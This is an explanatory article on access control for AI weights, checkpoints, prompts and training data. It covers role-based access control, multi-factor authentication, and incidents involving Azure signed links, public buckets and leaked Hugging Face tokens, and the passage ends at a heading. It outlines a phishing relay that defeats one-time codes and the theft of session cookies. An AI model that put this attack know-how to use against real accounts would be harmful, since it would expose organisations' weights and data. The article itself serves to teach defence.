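# Access control for model weights, prompts and training pipelines

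## What is protected and how a system decides who gets access

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may use a resource and what they may do with it. Organisations that build artificial intelligence (AI) apply it mainly to files, especially model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Training a large model takes many processors weeks or months, but a person with the right permissions can copy or overwrite the resulting files in minutes, and anyone who has a copy can run the model.

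Somebody may copy such a file, which security engineers call a loss of confidentiality, or alter it, which they call a loss of integrity. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked possible security projects by importance. Government policies to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, hardware that shields weights, code and data while a model runs came fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for weights came eighth. Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and helped to design the interviews. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what insiders think than of how large each risk is.

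### What an AI organisation holds

Weights exist in several forms. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. An adapter is a small file of extra weights loaded on top of a base model. It is made by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. A training artefact is any file that goes into or comes out of training, so the term also covers datasets, configurations and logs. The organisation also keeps source code and prompts. The most important prompt is the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's first message.

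| What the organisation holds | What a thief gains | What a saboteur gains |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working model to run or retrain at will | Control over the behaviour of every product that loads the file |
| Checkpoints | Often a working model, sometimes one that has had no safety training yet | A fault that later training carries forward, or the loss of the run if the copies disappear |
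| Adapters | A specialised skill, provided the thief also has the base model | Changed behaviour in one product, through a small file that reviewers may overlook |
| Fine-tuning data | Examples that took people a long time to write, and any customer records among them | A behaviour that the model picks up in training and that nobody intended |
| Prompts | The operator's instructions, and hints on how to get round them | An immediate change in a live product, with no training at all |
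| Code | Methods that carry over to later models | A change to whatever the code trains, serves or records |

Theft of weights is the hardest of these losses to undo. A developer who serves a model over the internet can close an abusive customer's account and filter what the model receives and returns, but can do neither for a copy on somebody else's machines. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that after exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of weights to the outside, the developer loses control of the model entirely and the new holder can fine-tune away its safety measures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the deliberate publication of weights in similar terms, saying that the risks spread internationally and irreversibly and that safeguards are relatively easy to remove. The same is true if a thief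 publishes a stolen copy, but in that case the developer never had the chance to test the model for public release.

Stealing code gives a thief something different from stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compared stolen weights with stolen know-how in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, written for RAND, a US research organisation. A thief who takes weights can use the model at once without doing any research, while one who takes a training method gets no working model but can apply the method to every later model they build. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training models on people's judgements of their output. Somebody who had obtained it before publication could have improved any language model they went on to train.

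That advantage depends on having the processors, data and engineers to exploit it, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge. A rival laboratory or a state can use stolen code directly, while a criminal gang would probably have to sell it. File permissions protect weights better than they protect methods, because weights can stay on a few servers, whereas one training recipe may exist as code on many laptops, as an internal document and in the memory of the people who wrote it. Somebody who can inspect the weights may also be able to work out some of the methods behind them.

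Sabotage and theft require different defences. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security controls, warns that altered weights can degrade a model's performance or enable targeted attacks. Two of the 19 controls it lists for weights check whether anyone has changed the file. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if even one number in the file does. An engineer records the hash when the checkpoint is finished, and the serving system recomputes it before loading the file.

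The check works only if the recorded fingerprint is stored somewhere the saboteur cannot write, since otherwise they can replace both the file and its fingerprint. A digital signature addresses this because producing a valid one requires a private key. Neither measure protects against theft, because copying leaves the original unchanged. They also miss changes made earlier in the pipeline, so if somebody tampers with the fine-tuning data, the resulting weights will still carry a valid signature.

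### One request from login to log entry

Suppose an engineer at a small laboratory wants to read a checkpoint saved by a training run. The file is stored in a bucket, a named container for files in cloud storage with its own access rules. When she requests the file, the system runs several checks before sending any data.

The first step is authentication, which establishes who or what is making a request. The engineer enters her username and password and gives a second proof, such as a hardware key. The login service checks these against its records and, if they match, opens a session. Her computer receives a temporary secret that identifies the session and attaches it to every later request, so she does not have to log in again for each file.

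Her command then goes to the storage system with the session, the operation (read) and the name of the checkpoint. The storage system now carries out authorisation, which means deciding whether a person or program may do what they have requested. It searches the permissions attached to the session for one that covers reading this file. If it finds one, it sends the data. Otherwise it returns an error, even though the engineer has proved her identity. In either case, a well-configured system adds a line to the audit log, which records who did what to which file, when and from where.

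Authentication and authorisation failures need different fixes, though people often confuse the two. If an outsider logs in with a stolen password and takes a checkpoint, the login was too weak, even though the permissions may have been exactly right. Only narrower permissions would stop a contractor who logs in properly and takes a checkpoint unrelated to his work, because he is an insider, someone who already has legitimate access.

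### Role-based access control

The simplest way to store permissions is a list for each user. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regards that as costly and prone to error, and its *Role Based Access Control RBAC* describes how an alternative replaced it. In role-based access control (RBAC), administrators attach permissions to roles and assign those roles to people or programs. When an engineer changes teams, administrators replace her role and don't have to find and remove her old permissions one at a time. David Ferraiolo and Rick Kuhn formalised the idea in 1992. It became an American national standard in 2004 and was revised in 2012.

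Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, gave exact definitions in a public draft. They start from these sets:

- USERS, the people who make requests. The authors keep to human beings for simplicity and note that the concept extends to machines and autonomous agents.
- ROLES, the job functions in the organisation.
- OPS and OBS, the operations (such as read) and the objects (such as a file) to which they apply.
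- PRMS, the permissions. A permission approves an operation on one or more objects, for instance (read, checkpoint 41).
- SESSIONS. Each session belongs to one user and has some of that user's roles switched on.

Two relations connect the sets. User assignment, UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, lists which users hold which roles. Permission assignment, PA ⊆ PRMS × ROLES, lists which permissions belong to which roles. Both are many-to-many, so one user can hold several roles and one permission can belong to several roles. A session *s* may activate only roles that its user holds under UA, and session_roles(*s*) is the set of roles it has activated.

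The rule that allows or refuses a request then fits on one line:

CheckAccess(*s*, *op*, *ob*) is true if and only if session *s* has an active role *r* (*r* ∈ session_roles(*s*)) that is assigned permission to perform operation *op* on object *ob* (((*op*, *ob*), *r*) ∈ PA).

The system allows the operation if at least one active role has the permission, and refuses it otherwise. The engineer in the example can read the checkpoint because the role "pre-training engineer" is active in her session and PA contains the pair that links reading that checkpoint to that role.

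The system therefore denies any request that the tables do not allow. The model also has no negative permissions, so one role cannot cancel what another grants, and each additional active role can only widen what a session may do. A person who has changed jobs three times and kept all the old roles may hold a combination that no one would have approved as a whole.

Ferraiolo and colleagues added two optional constraints for such combinations. Static separation of duty is defined by a pair (*rs*, *n*), where *rs* is a set of roles and *n* is at least 2. No user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. A company might use it to stop one person from both requesting a payment and approving it. Dynamic separation of duty has the same form but applies to a session, so a user may hold both roles but cannot have both active at once.

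### A worked example

A small laboratory might keep its files in five stores. *Base* holds the checkpoints from pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. *Tuning* holds fine-tuning data and adapters. *Registry* is a model registry, a service that stores models by name and version and controls who may download or replace them. *Results* holds test results, and *Log* is the audit log.

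The laboratory has five roles, four for people and one for the inference service, the program that runs the model for customers. Deploying means choosing which version in the Registry customers will use. Writing to the Registry adds a new version and cannot overwrite an old one.

| Role | List | Read | Write | Delete | Deploy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training engineer | Base | Base | Base | none | none |
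| Fine-tuning engineer | Base, Tuning, Registry | Base, Tuning | Tuning, Registry | Tuning | none |
| Inference service | Registry | Registry | none | none | none |
| Evaluator | Registry, Results | Results | Results | none | Registry |
| Auditor | all five stores | Log | none | none | none |

Listing and reading are separate permissions because a file's name reveals much less than its contents. The auditor can confirm that a checkpoint exists and see from the Log who opened it, but cannot open it. The evaluator cannot read weights either. In this laboratory, the inference service loads each candidate on a closed test address, and the evaluator tests its behaviour by sending prompts there. Nobody can delete a base checkpoint by hand; an automatic rule, outside the five roles, deletes old ones.

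The split between writing and deploying gives the most protection against sabotage. A fine-tuning engineer can add a new version to the Registry but can't release it, and an evaluator can release a version but can't alter it. This fails if one person holds both roles, so the laboratory adds the static constraint ({fine-tuning engineer, evaluator}, 2), which prevents anyone from being assigned both. Getting a doctored model to customers through these two roles then takes two people, or one person with a stolen login for the other role.

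The table follows the principle of least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the permissions its task needs. It contains 24 of 105 possible grants, counting deployment for the Registry only. Access could be stricter. The fine-tuning engineer needs a base checkpoint to train on, but perhaps only the training program needs to read the file. Small laboratories tend to accept this extra access because people want to inspect weights when a run goes wrong.

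Suppose the inference service fails because a new part of the Registry lies outside its permissions. An administrator in a hurry gives the service's role read access to all five stores. The service starts working, and the administrator leaves the broad access in place.

The inference service is the only one of the five roles that handles requests from the public, so it is the role an attacker is most likely to compromise through a software flaw. Before the four entries were added to PA, an attacker who did so could read the models in the Registry. With those entries, the attacker can also read every unreleased base checkpoint, including those with no safety training; the fine-tuning data, with whatever customer records it contains; test results that show where the models fail; and an audit log that shows which employees open which files.

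Excess permissions tend to pile up because, unlike missing ones, they do not cause error messages or complaints. Somebody has to look for them, but the early standard by Ferraiolo and colleagues did not require products to show which permissions a role carries. It required them to show which users hold a role, but left the permission listing optional because many well-accepted systems could not provide it. An administrator with only the mandatory functions could therefore have listed everyone in a role without being able to find out what the role allowed them to do.

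### Why the second proof matters, and which kind

Even carefully designed roles don't stop a stranger who can log in as an engineer. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires two different kinds of proof at login, from among something the user knows (a password), something the user has (a phone or a hardware key) and something the user is (a fingerprint). A thief who has only the password can't log in.

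A common second proof is a one-time code. An app on the engineer's phone and the login service share a secret, and both compute the same short number from it and the current time. She types in the number, and the service compares it with its own. The code expires quickly, so writing it down for next week is useless. An attacker who uses it immediately has no such problem, and a fake login page makes that possible:

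1. The engineer follows a link in a message to a page that looks like her company's login page, at a slightly different address.
2. She enters her username and password. The attacker's program passes them straight to the real site.
3. The real site accepts the password and requests a code. The fake page displays the same request.
4. She types the code from her phone, and the program forwards it while it is still valid.
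5. The real site opens a session and sends the session secret to the attacker's program, which is now logged in as the engineer.

The mathematics of the code worked, but nothing tied the code to the page where she typed it. The code therefore lacks phishing resistance, which *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the NIST rules on authentication (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), defines as keeping login secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Under these rules, no method in which the user types in a code by hand counts as phishing-resistant.

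A hardware key is a small device that stores cryptographic secrets and signs messages with them, so the engineer does not have to type in a secret. When the engineer registers the key with a site, the key creates a secret for that site's address alone, and the site keeps a matching public value for checking signatures. At each later login, the site sends a new random challenge. The browser passes the challenge to the key along with the address of the page that is actually open, and the key signs with the secret for that address.

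The browser reports the fake page's address to the key, which has no secret for that address and cannot produce the signature the real site needs. Even if the engineer is completely deceived, the attacker has no valid signature to forward. NIST calls this verifier name binding and gives WebAuthn, the web standard behind such keys, as an example. It rates another method, channel binding, as even more secure because it ties the login to one particular encrypted connection. That protection holds even if the attacker has wrongly obtained a certificate for the real site's name.

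The protection a key gives also depends on how people register it. If someone can register a new key after logging in with only a password, a thief who has the password can register their own key and then pass every check.

### How well MFA works

The best documented measurement for company accounts is now several years old. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied users of Azure Active Directory, the Microsoft service many organisations use to log in their staff. The study covered active accounts, with and without multifactor authentication, that had come up for review because of suspicious activity between 22 April and 22 September 2022. Specialists later reviewed a sample of the sessions and judged from the account logs whether an intruder had got in.

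Manual review cannot cover hundreds of millions of accounts, so the study used a method that epidemiologists use to estimate how many people take illegal drugs. Researchers count the cases in a known group, estimate from a random sample what share of all cases that group represents, and divide the count by the share. The reviewers found 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without. These made up an estimated 2.20% to 3.01% of all compromised accounts with MFA and 0.18% to 0.26% of those without, which gave median estimates of 59,414 compromised accounts with MFA and 7,085,925 without.

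That is 0.0079% of all accounts in the first category and 1.0071% in the second. Meyer and colleagues calculated the risk reduction as one would for a vaccine, as 1 − 0.0079/1.0071, or 99.22%.

A second test looked at accounts whose passwords had already leaked. Among 128,000 of them, the team found 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had demonstrably tried the stolen password. MFA stopped 98.56% of those attempts. Failure rates differed by method:

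| Second proof | Share of attempts that got through |
|---|---|
| Notification in Microsoft's app | 0.97% |
| One-time code from the app | 0.99% |
| Code by text message | 1.66% |
| All methods | 1.44% |

Meyer and colleagues describe text messages as 40.8% less effective than the app, but this figure seems to compare failures, since the app let through about 41% fewer attacks. The app stopped roughly 99.0% of attacks, and text messages stopped roughly 98.3%.

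Several things limit what an AI laboratory can take from this. All six authors worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service. Nobody assigned MFA at random, and organisations that switch it on probably take other precautions too, which may account for part of the 99.22%. The study counted only accounts with suspicious activity, so it would miss an intruder who raised no suspicion. The breakdown by method does not include hardware keys. The attackers were whoever was attacking business accounts in 2022, and most of them would not have been after a particular file. An earlier Google study of consumer accounts, which Meyer and colleagues cite, found that login challenges and MFA stopped 100% of automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. For an organisation that holds valuable weights, the relevant figure is the 76%, which is well below 99.22%.

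Newer figures are available, but they don't repeat the same measurement. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), using data from July 2024 to June 2025, reports that MFA can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. This agrees with the 2023 result, but a round number from the vendor is weaker evidence than a study that describes its sample and calculations. The 99.97% figure for phishing-resistant MFA in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) measures how widely the company has deployed it internally, not how many attacks it stops.

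### What MFA leaves open

The mix of attacks explains much of MFA's success. According to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement*, more than 97% of identity attacks consist of guessing passwords, either by trying many on one account or a few common ones on many accounts. Any second proof of identity stops nearly all of these. SOCRadar, a security company, summarizes the same data and puts token theft, login relays and attacks on the MFA system itself at less than 3% combined. These figures count attacks and don't measure damage, and an attacker who wants a particular checkpoint has good reason to use one of the rarer methods.

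An attacker can get around a secure login by stealing the session that follows it. After the engineer logs in, her browser stores a session secret, usually in a cookie, which is a small piece of data it sends to the site with each request. NIST accepts such cookies only as short-term secrets for maintaining a session, not as proof of identity. If malicious software on her laptop copies the cookie, the thief can use it on another machine to take over her session. Her hardware key can't prevent this because it was checked only at login. Shorter sessions give the thief less time but make everyone log in more often.

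Programs are a second gap in MFA coverage. The inference service in the example logs in through a service account, an identity used by a program rather than a person, and a program can't touch a physical security key. Help Net Security identifies service accounts and other non-human identities as a particular gap. They generally rely on an access token or a similar credential. An access token is a secret string that grants its holder permissions without a login, so anyone who finds one in a shared file or published code can use it. A signed link, a web address that includes permission to reach stored files, works the same way.

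In all these cases authentication has failed or never took place, and how much the intruder can take depends on authorisation. A thief with the auditor's session can read the Log and the names of the files. A thief with the inference service's token also gets the Registry, or all five stores if the administrator never corrected that evening's grant.

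## Microsoft's over-permissive storage link, 2020 to 2023

On 20 July 2020, researchers at Microsoft published a signed link that gave the public access to far more than they intended. They had put code and image-recognition models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in a repository called robust-models-transfer. The instructions told readers to download the models from an address in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which carried its own permission, so readers did not need to log in. When outsiders tested the link in 2023, it opened the entire storage account that held the models, including 38 terabytes of private data.

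The outsiders worked for Wiz, a cloud security company, and were scanning the internet for misconfigured storage. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* says they found the link and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft cancelled the link two days later, and both companies published accounts on 18 September. The private data included backups of two employees' computers, in which Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees.

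### Scope, permissions and expiry

An Azure storage account holds files in containers. A signed link can cover one file, one container or the whole account, and the leak happened because whoever made this link chose the whole account. If the link had covered only the container with the models, strangers could have read only what Microsoft was already giving away.

The link also granted full control, although downloading requires only read permission. A stranger could have deleted or overwritten the models. The files were in a format that can run code when loaded, so an altered model could have infected anyone who trusted Microsoft's repository. Limiting the link to the public models would not have removed this risk, since those were the files most worth altering. Neither company reports that anyone altered them. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes other Microsoft links with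 the same fault, which could have let an attacker replace releases of PC Manager, a Microsoft maintenance program for Windows.

The first version of the link was due to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October, somebody replaced it with a version valid until 6 October 2051. Neither Microsoft nor Wiz explains why, but most likely downloads stopped working and somebody chose a distant date to prevent that from happening again. If the team had let the link lapse, the exposure would have ended about 20 months earlier. Wiz gives the scope and permissions only of the link it found in 2023, so the first version may have granted less access.

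### Where the two companies disagree

Microsoft (2023) and Wiz agree on the main events but differ in emphasis. Each has a commercial interest in its version, since Microsoft sells Azure and Wiz sells tools that find such links. Wiz's report includes instructions for customers on using those tools.

Microsoft describes the loss as information about two former employees. It says that no customer data was exposed and that no other internal services were at risk. Its account does not mention the 38 terabytes, the passwords or the possibility of overwriting models. The backups contained passwords to Microsoft services, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about internal services, although the passwords may have been out of date because both employees had left.

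Microsoft and Wiz also differ over the cause. Microsoft says Azure had no flaw and an employee mishandled a secret. Wiz blames Azure's design, because administrators had no way to see or track links of this type. The explanations are compatible, since a person chose bad settings and the design made it unlikely that a colleague would notice.

The link was invisible inside Azure, but it appeared in code published in one of Microsoft's public repositories, which the company regularly scans for leaked secrets. Microsoft admits that its scanner detected the link and that the finding was wrongly marked as a false positive. Shir Tamari of Wiz told TechTarget that "practically anyone" could have discovered and exploited the link. Neither company reports that anyone else did, though Azure records the use of such links only if the customer has switched on logging for that account.

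### How Azure signs a link

Azure's name for a signed link is a shared access signature, or SAS, and the type in this case was an account SAS. Every storage account has secret account keys, each of which gives complete control over the account. Wiz describes what happens when somebody makes a link in the Azure website, and Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* specifies the calculation:

1. The user chooses the scope, permissions and expiry date, and the browser downloads an account key, *K*, from Azure.
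2. The browser writes the settings into a single text, *m*, one per line. They include the account name, permissions, start time, expiry time and any limit on the network addresses that may use the link.
3. The browser computes the signature, sig = Base64(HMAC-SHA256(*K*, *m*)).
4. It attaches the settings and the signature to the storage address, which completes the link.

HMAC-SHA256 is a keyed hash, a fingerprint that depends on both the text and a secret key. Base64 only turns the result into ordinary characters. When a request arrives, Azure rebuilds *m* from the settings in the link, computes the signature with its own copy of *K* and compares it with the signature in the link. The setting "sp=r" gives permission to read, and "sp=rw" gives permission to read and write. If a user adds the "w" by hand, *m* changes, the signatures differ and Azure refuses the request. The signature also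 covers the expiry date, so in October 2021 nobody could extend the old link by editing it, and somebody with access to an account key had to sign a new one.

The browser signs the link on the user's own machine. Azure supplies the key but keeps no record that the link exists. In role-based access control terms, the link's holder is missing from the user assignments and the permission it grants is missing from the permission assignments. An administrator could have reviewed every role on the storage account without finding anything wrong, and the account looked private.

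Cancelling a link is disruptive for the same reason. Azure keeps no list of links, so it cannot cancel just one. The only part of an account SAS that the administrator controls is *K*, and replacing *K* invalidates every link signed with it. Programs that use the key directly also stop working. The administrator cannot warn everyone affected, because nobody knows how many links are in circulation.

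In its account of the incident, Microsoft says customers can revoke a link at any time by replacing the key, which is true but leaves out that cost. It also recommends tying links to a stored access policy, a rule kept on Azure's side that an administrator can later delete. That is good advice for some links, but an account SAS does not support stored access policies. The researchers would have had to choose another type, and Microsoft's *Delegate access by using a shared access signature* lists three:

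| Type of link | Key that signs it | Widest reach | Longest life | How to cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account SAS | Account key | The whole account, across several storage services | No fixed limit | Replace the account key |
| Service SAS | Account key | Resources in one storage service | No fixed limit | Delete its stored access policy if it has one; otherwise replace the account key |
| User delegation SAS | Temporary key issued to a logged-in identity | One bucket | Seven days | Remove the identity's role, or revoke all temporary keys for the storage account at once |

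The user delegation SAS is by far the safest of these for sharing files. Microsoft made a preview of it available in September 2019 (*Announcing user delegation SAS tokens preview for Azure Storage blobs*), ten months before the researchers published their link.

### What Azure has changed since

A customer can still create a link like the one from 2021. Azure now offers ways to block it, but the customer has to turn them on.

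One is an upper limit on how long links may last. In November 2024, Microsoft's *Configure an expiration policy for shared access signatures* still described this as a recommended limit. The current edition offers a choice between "Log" and "Block". Azure subtracts the link's start time from its expiry time and compares the result with the limit. Under "Block", it refuses a link that lasts too long or has no start time. Under "Log", the default, it serves the files anyway and writes a warning to the log only if the customer has set up logging. With the default action and a limit of one day, a link valid until 2051 would still open the account.

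Customers can also reject all requests signed with an account key, which disables account and service SAS links but not user delegation links. Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* says Azure accepts key-signed requests by default. Some Azure services use account keys themselves and lose access when a customer blocks them, which may be why Microsoft hasn't changed the default. Customers with many accounts can apply a central rule, and Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* advises them to list the accounts that violate it before blocking anything.

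Disabling the account keys also closes a gap in Azure's role system. Several built-in roles let people manage a storage account without granting them permission to read its files. But these roles also let them fetch the account key, and anybody with the key can read every file. A reviewer who looks only for read permissions will miss these people.

Identity-backed links have become more flexible. In January 2026, a Microsoft employee who posts as ellievail announced in *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues* (2026) that they now work for those services as well as for ordinary files. Since April, customers have also been able to limit a link to a single folder within a bucket (despindola, 2026, *Prefix-scoped access for User Delegation SAS is now generally available*). A version still in preview names the person or program that may use the link and requires that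 user to log in first, so nobody else who finds the link can use it (ellievail, 2026, *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*).

Microsoft is going further in Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach data in Microsoft 365. From 1 April 2027, certain Graph file services will stop issuing URLs that carry their own permission. Microsoft's *Pre-authenticated (tempauth) URLs are retiring* (2026) tells developers to send an access token from the company's login service with each request instead. Azure Storage has no such deadline for account SAS links.

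### The same link, written correctly

To offer the same models through a signed link today, the researchers should first create a separate storage account that holds only files for release, with the models in one bucket. Wiz also recommends this step, which is the most valuable because it still helps when every later setting is wrong. The researchers should then turn off key-signed requests on the new account and block links that last longer than an hour.

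Next they create a service account for a small program that will issue the links. It needs two roles. "Storage Blob Data Reader", assigned on the one bucket, lets it read the models. "Storage Blob Delegator", assigned on the storage account, lets it request temporary signing keys. The program logs in to Entra ID, the newer name for Azure Active Directory, receives a signing key and uses it to produce a link with these settings:

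```
sp=r                        read only
sr=c                        one bucket
st=2026-10-12T09:00:00Z     valid from 09:00
se=2026-10-12T10:00:00Z     expires at 10:00
spr=https                   encrypted connections only
skoid=<identity>            the service account behind the link
sktid=<organisation>        the organisation it belongs to
skt=2026-10-12T09:00:00Z    signing key valid from 09:00
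ske=2026-10-12T10:00:00Z    signing key expires at 10:00
sks=b                       key valid for file storage
skv=2022-11-02              version that issued the key
sv=2022-11-02               version that checks the link
sig=<signature>
```

The real link joins the settings on one line, without the comments. A developer can also create a link from the command line. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS for a container or blob* says the tool then requests the signing key automatically and gives the key the same start and expiry times as the link.

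When somebody uses the link, Azure checks the permissions written in it and also those of the service account. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* defines the result as the overlap between the two:

permissions of the link's user = permissions of the signing identity ∩ permissions in the link

That rule limits the damage from the mistakes of 2020 and 2021. If an engineer writes "sp=rwd" to allow reading, writing and deleting, the link still allows only reading, because the service account has no permission to write or delete. If the engineer points the link at a different bucket, Azure denies access because the service account can read only one bucket. An expiry date in 2051 also fails, because the signing key lasts at most seven days. An account SAS lacks these limits because the key that signs it has every permission.

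Cancelling the link is easier too. An administrator can remove the service account's read role, which disables all the links that account has issued without affecting anyone else's. Revoking the temporary signing keys is quicker, but Azure revokes them for the whole storage account at once, so links that other identities have issued also stop working. Azure caches keys and role assignments, so either step may take time to work.

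The weakness of this design is that its links last an hour, while a link on a GitHub page has to work for years. The page therefore has to send readers to the small program, which signs a new link for each download. Somebody must keep that program running, and a research group that has finished its paper may not want to. Setting the expiry date 30 years away avoided that work, but it was a bad solution.

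A simpler solution for models that anyone may download would be to keep the separate account and let people read that one bucket without a signature. There would then be no secret to leak. The researchers couldn't block individual readers, but a public release doesn't need that. Private files would stay safe only as long as nobody put them in the public bucket.

### How buckets become public by mistake

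Many organisations have opened a bucket on purpose and then stored something private in it, or have opened one without realising. The mistake usually takes one of four forms:

| Mistake | Who can get in | Why people miss it |
|---|---|---|
| A public permission on individual files | Anyone who has or guesses a file's address | The bucket's own policy may look strict |
| A bucket policy that admits everyone | Anyone | Somebody added it to make a download work |
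| A rule that admits every logged-in customer of the cloud provider | Anyone who opens an account with the provider | "Authenticated users" sounds like the organisation's own staff |
| A signed link with too much scope, permission or time | Anyone who obtains the link | The bucket appears private |

The "authenticated users" mistake is to confuse authentication with authorisation. Amazon's S3 storage service has a group with that name that includes every customer of Amazon's cloud. Google's cloud has a similar setting that covers anyone with a Google account.

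### One anonymous request through Amazon S3

S3 is an example of a modern storage service designed to catch these mistakes. If someone requests a checkpoint from an S3 bucket without logging in or signing the request, S3 cannot connect the request to any user or role, so only rules attached to the bucket or the file can permit it. These rules can be in a bucket policy, which covers all or part of a bucket, or in an access control list, which is an older and simpler list of permissions on a bucket or a single file.

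Amazon also offers a set of overriding switches called Block Public Access. Two of them stop people from adding new public rules. The other two make S3 disregard public rules that already exist, and those decide what happens to the stranger's request. Customers can set the switches for a bucket or for their whole account, and S3 applies the stricter setting. In a slightly simplified form, S3 sends the file if and only if

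¬*D* ∧ ((*P* ∧ ¬*R*) ∨ (*A* ∧ ¬*I*))

where:

- *D* means that a policy explicitly forbids the request.
- *P* means that the bucket policy lets everyone read the file.
- *R* means that the switch against public bucket policies is on.
- *A* means that an access control list lets everyone read the file.
- *I* means that the switch against public access control lists is on.

If no rule gives strangers access, *P* and *A* are both false and S3 denies them access. If an engineer then adds a policy that lets everyone read the bucket, *P* becomes true, but S3 still denies access as long as *R* is on. The engineer has to make two mistakes, or one mistake and one deliberate decision, to expose the checkpoint. The formula leaves out policies that admit only particular network addresses, which S3 generally does not count as public.

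Since April 2023, Amazon has turned on all four switches and disabled access control lists for every new bucket. Before then, the switches were on by default for buckets made through Amazon's website, but not necessarily for those made by a program. The change did not affect existing buckets.

Azure made a similar change that year. Its storage accounts and buckets each have a setting for anonymous access, and an anonymous request succeeds only if both allow it (Microsoft, *Configure anonymous read access for containers and blobs*). New accounts have refused anonymous access by default since September 2023 if customers create them on the Azure website, and since November 2023 if they use other tools. Chakraborti (2023) announced the change in *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts*. The change also left existing accounts as they were and let customers opt out.

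### Why exposures continued

Safer defaults protect new storage that nobody has reconfigured. They do little for an organisation with ten years of old buckets until somebody checks each bucket. Many organisations also have good reasons to publish files, so they turn the protection off for one bucket, and a colleague later uses that bucket for something else.

The defaults do not restrict signed links either. S3 treats a signed request as coming from the identity that signed it, so Block Public Access does not apply. Likewise, Azure's new default would not have stopped the 2020 link, because the storage account was already private and every request that used the link carried a valid signature.

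Organisations also keep private data in systems that Amazon's and Azure's bucket defaults do not protect. In January 2025, Wiz researchers found a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, that anybody on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' conversations and secret keys, and it accepted commands that could have changed or deleted data. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem. This was a worse failure of access control than Microsoft's, because a stranger needed only the database's address, not a signed link.

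In March 2026 *Fortune* reported that nearly 3,000 unpublished Anthropic files were publicly accessible in the system the company used to manage its website. Unlike S3, which keeps files private by default, this system gave uploaded files a public address unless somebody marked them private. One file was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic blamed human error in the system's configuration. The material was much less sensitive than DeepSeek's logs, and much of it was meant to be published eventually.

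Requesting the files from outside without logging in would have missed Microsoft's link, because the storage account correctly refused any request without a signature. Somebody had to search the places where people paste links, as Microsoft's scanner did, and then take the result seriously.

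## Leaked access tokens at Hugging Face, 2023 to 2026

Programmers paste access tokens into public code, just as they paste signed links. In November 2023, researchers at Lasso Security, which sells security for AI systems, searched for tokens to accounts on Hugging Face, the best-known public model registry. They found 1,681 that still worked (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). Some gave the researchers control over models with millions of downloads.

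Hugging Face says its registry, the Hub, hosts over 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million small applications. Each model or dataset has its own repository, which keeps earlier versions of the files. A company or research group can open an organisation account, add its staff as members and keep private repositories next to its public ones.

### Who may download, upload or replace a model

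Anyone can download an ordinary public model. For private models, and for any change to a model, the Hub checks the person's role in the organisation that owns it. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* describes four roles:

| Role | Download private models | Upload a new model | Change existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes | No | No |
| Contributor | Yes | Yes | Only those in repositories the member created |
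| Write | Yes | Yes | All |
| Admin | Yes | Yes | All, and can also manage members |

Somebody given the write role to maintain one model can delete every model the organisation has. Organisations on paid plans can narrow this access with resource groups, described in Hugging Face's *Advanced Access Control in Organizations with Resource Groups*. An administrator puts related repositories in a group and gives each member a separate role there. Members outside the group cannot see its private repositories. The small laboratory described earlier could put its base checkpoints in one group and its adapters in another, then give the fine-tuning engineer read access to the first and write access to the second.

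Hugging Face has since added a fifth role, "no_access", for members who should have access only to groups that somebody adds them to. Administrators have to be careful when they set a group to admit all members automatically, because the broader version of that setting also admits people with "no_access".

Authors can gate a public model on Hugging Face so that people must request access before downloading it. They can also require details such as the person's company and country. By default, Hugging Face accepts requests automatically, so a gate mostly gives the authors a list of names unless they switch to manual review. Authors can later reject a user who was accepted, but this does not delete any copy the user has already downloaded.

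### What a token may do

The owner of a training script creates an access token, which the script sends with each request. Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three kinds. A read token can download whatever its owner can download, including private models in every organisation the owner belongs to. A write token can also change whatever its owner can change. A fine-grained token covers only the repositories and actions that its owner selects.

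As with Azure's user delegation links, a token grants only the permissions that its scope and its owner's role both allow. A write token therefore cannot change an organisation's models if its owner has only the read role there, whereas an administrator's can change all of them because its scope excludes nothing. The same rule makes read and write tokens awkward for companies, because they work in every organisation their owner belongs to. A token made for one employer's project may also give access to the private models of the owner's former university group.

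### Lasso's search

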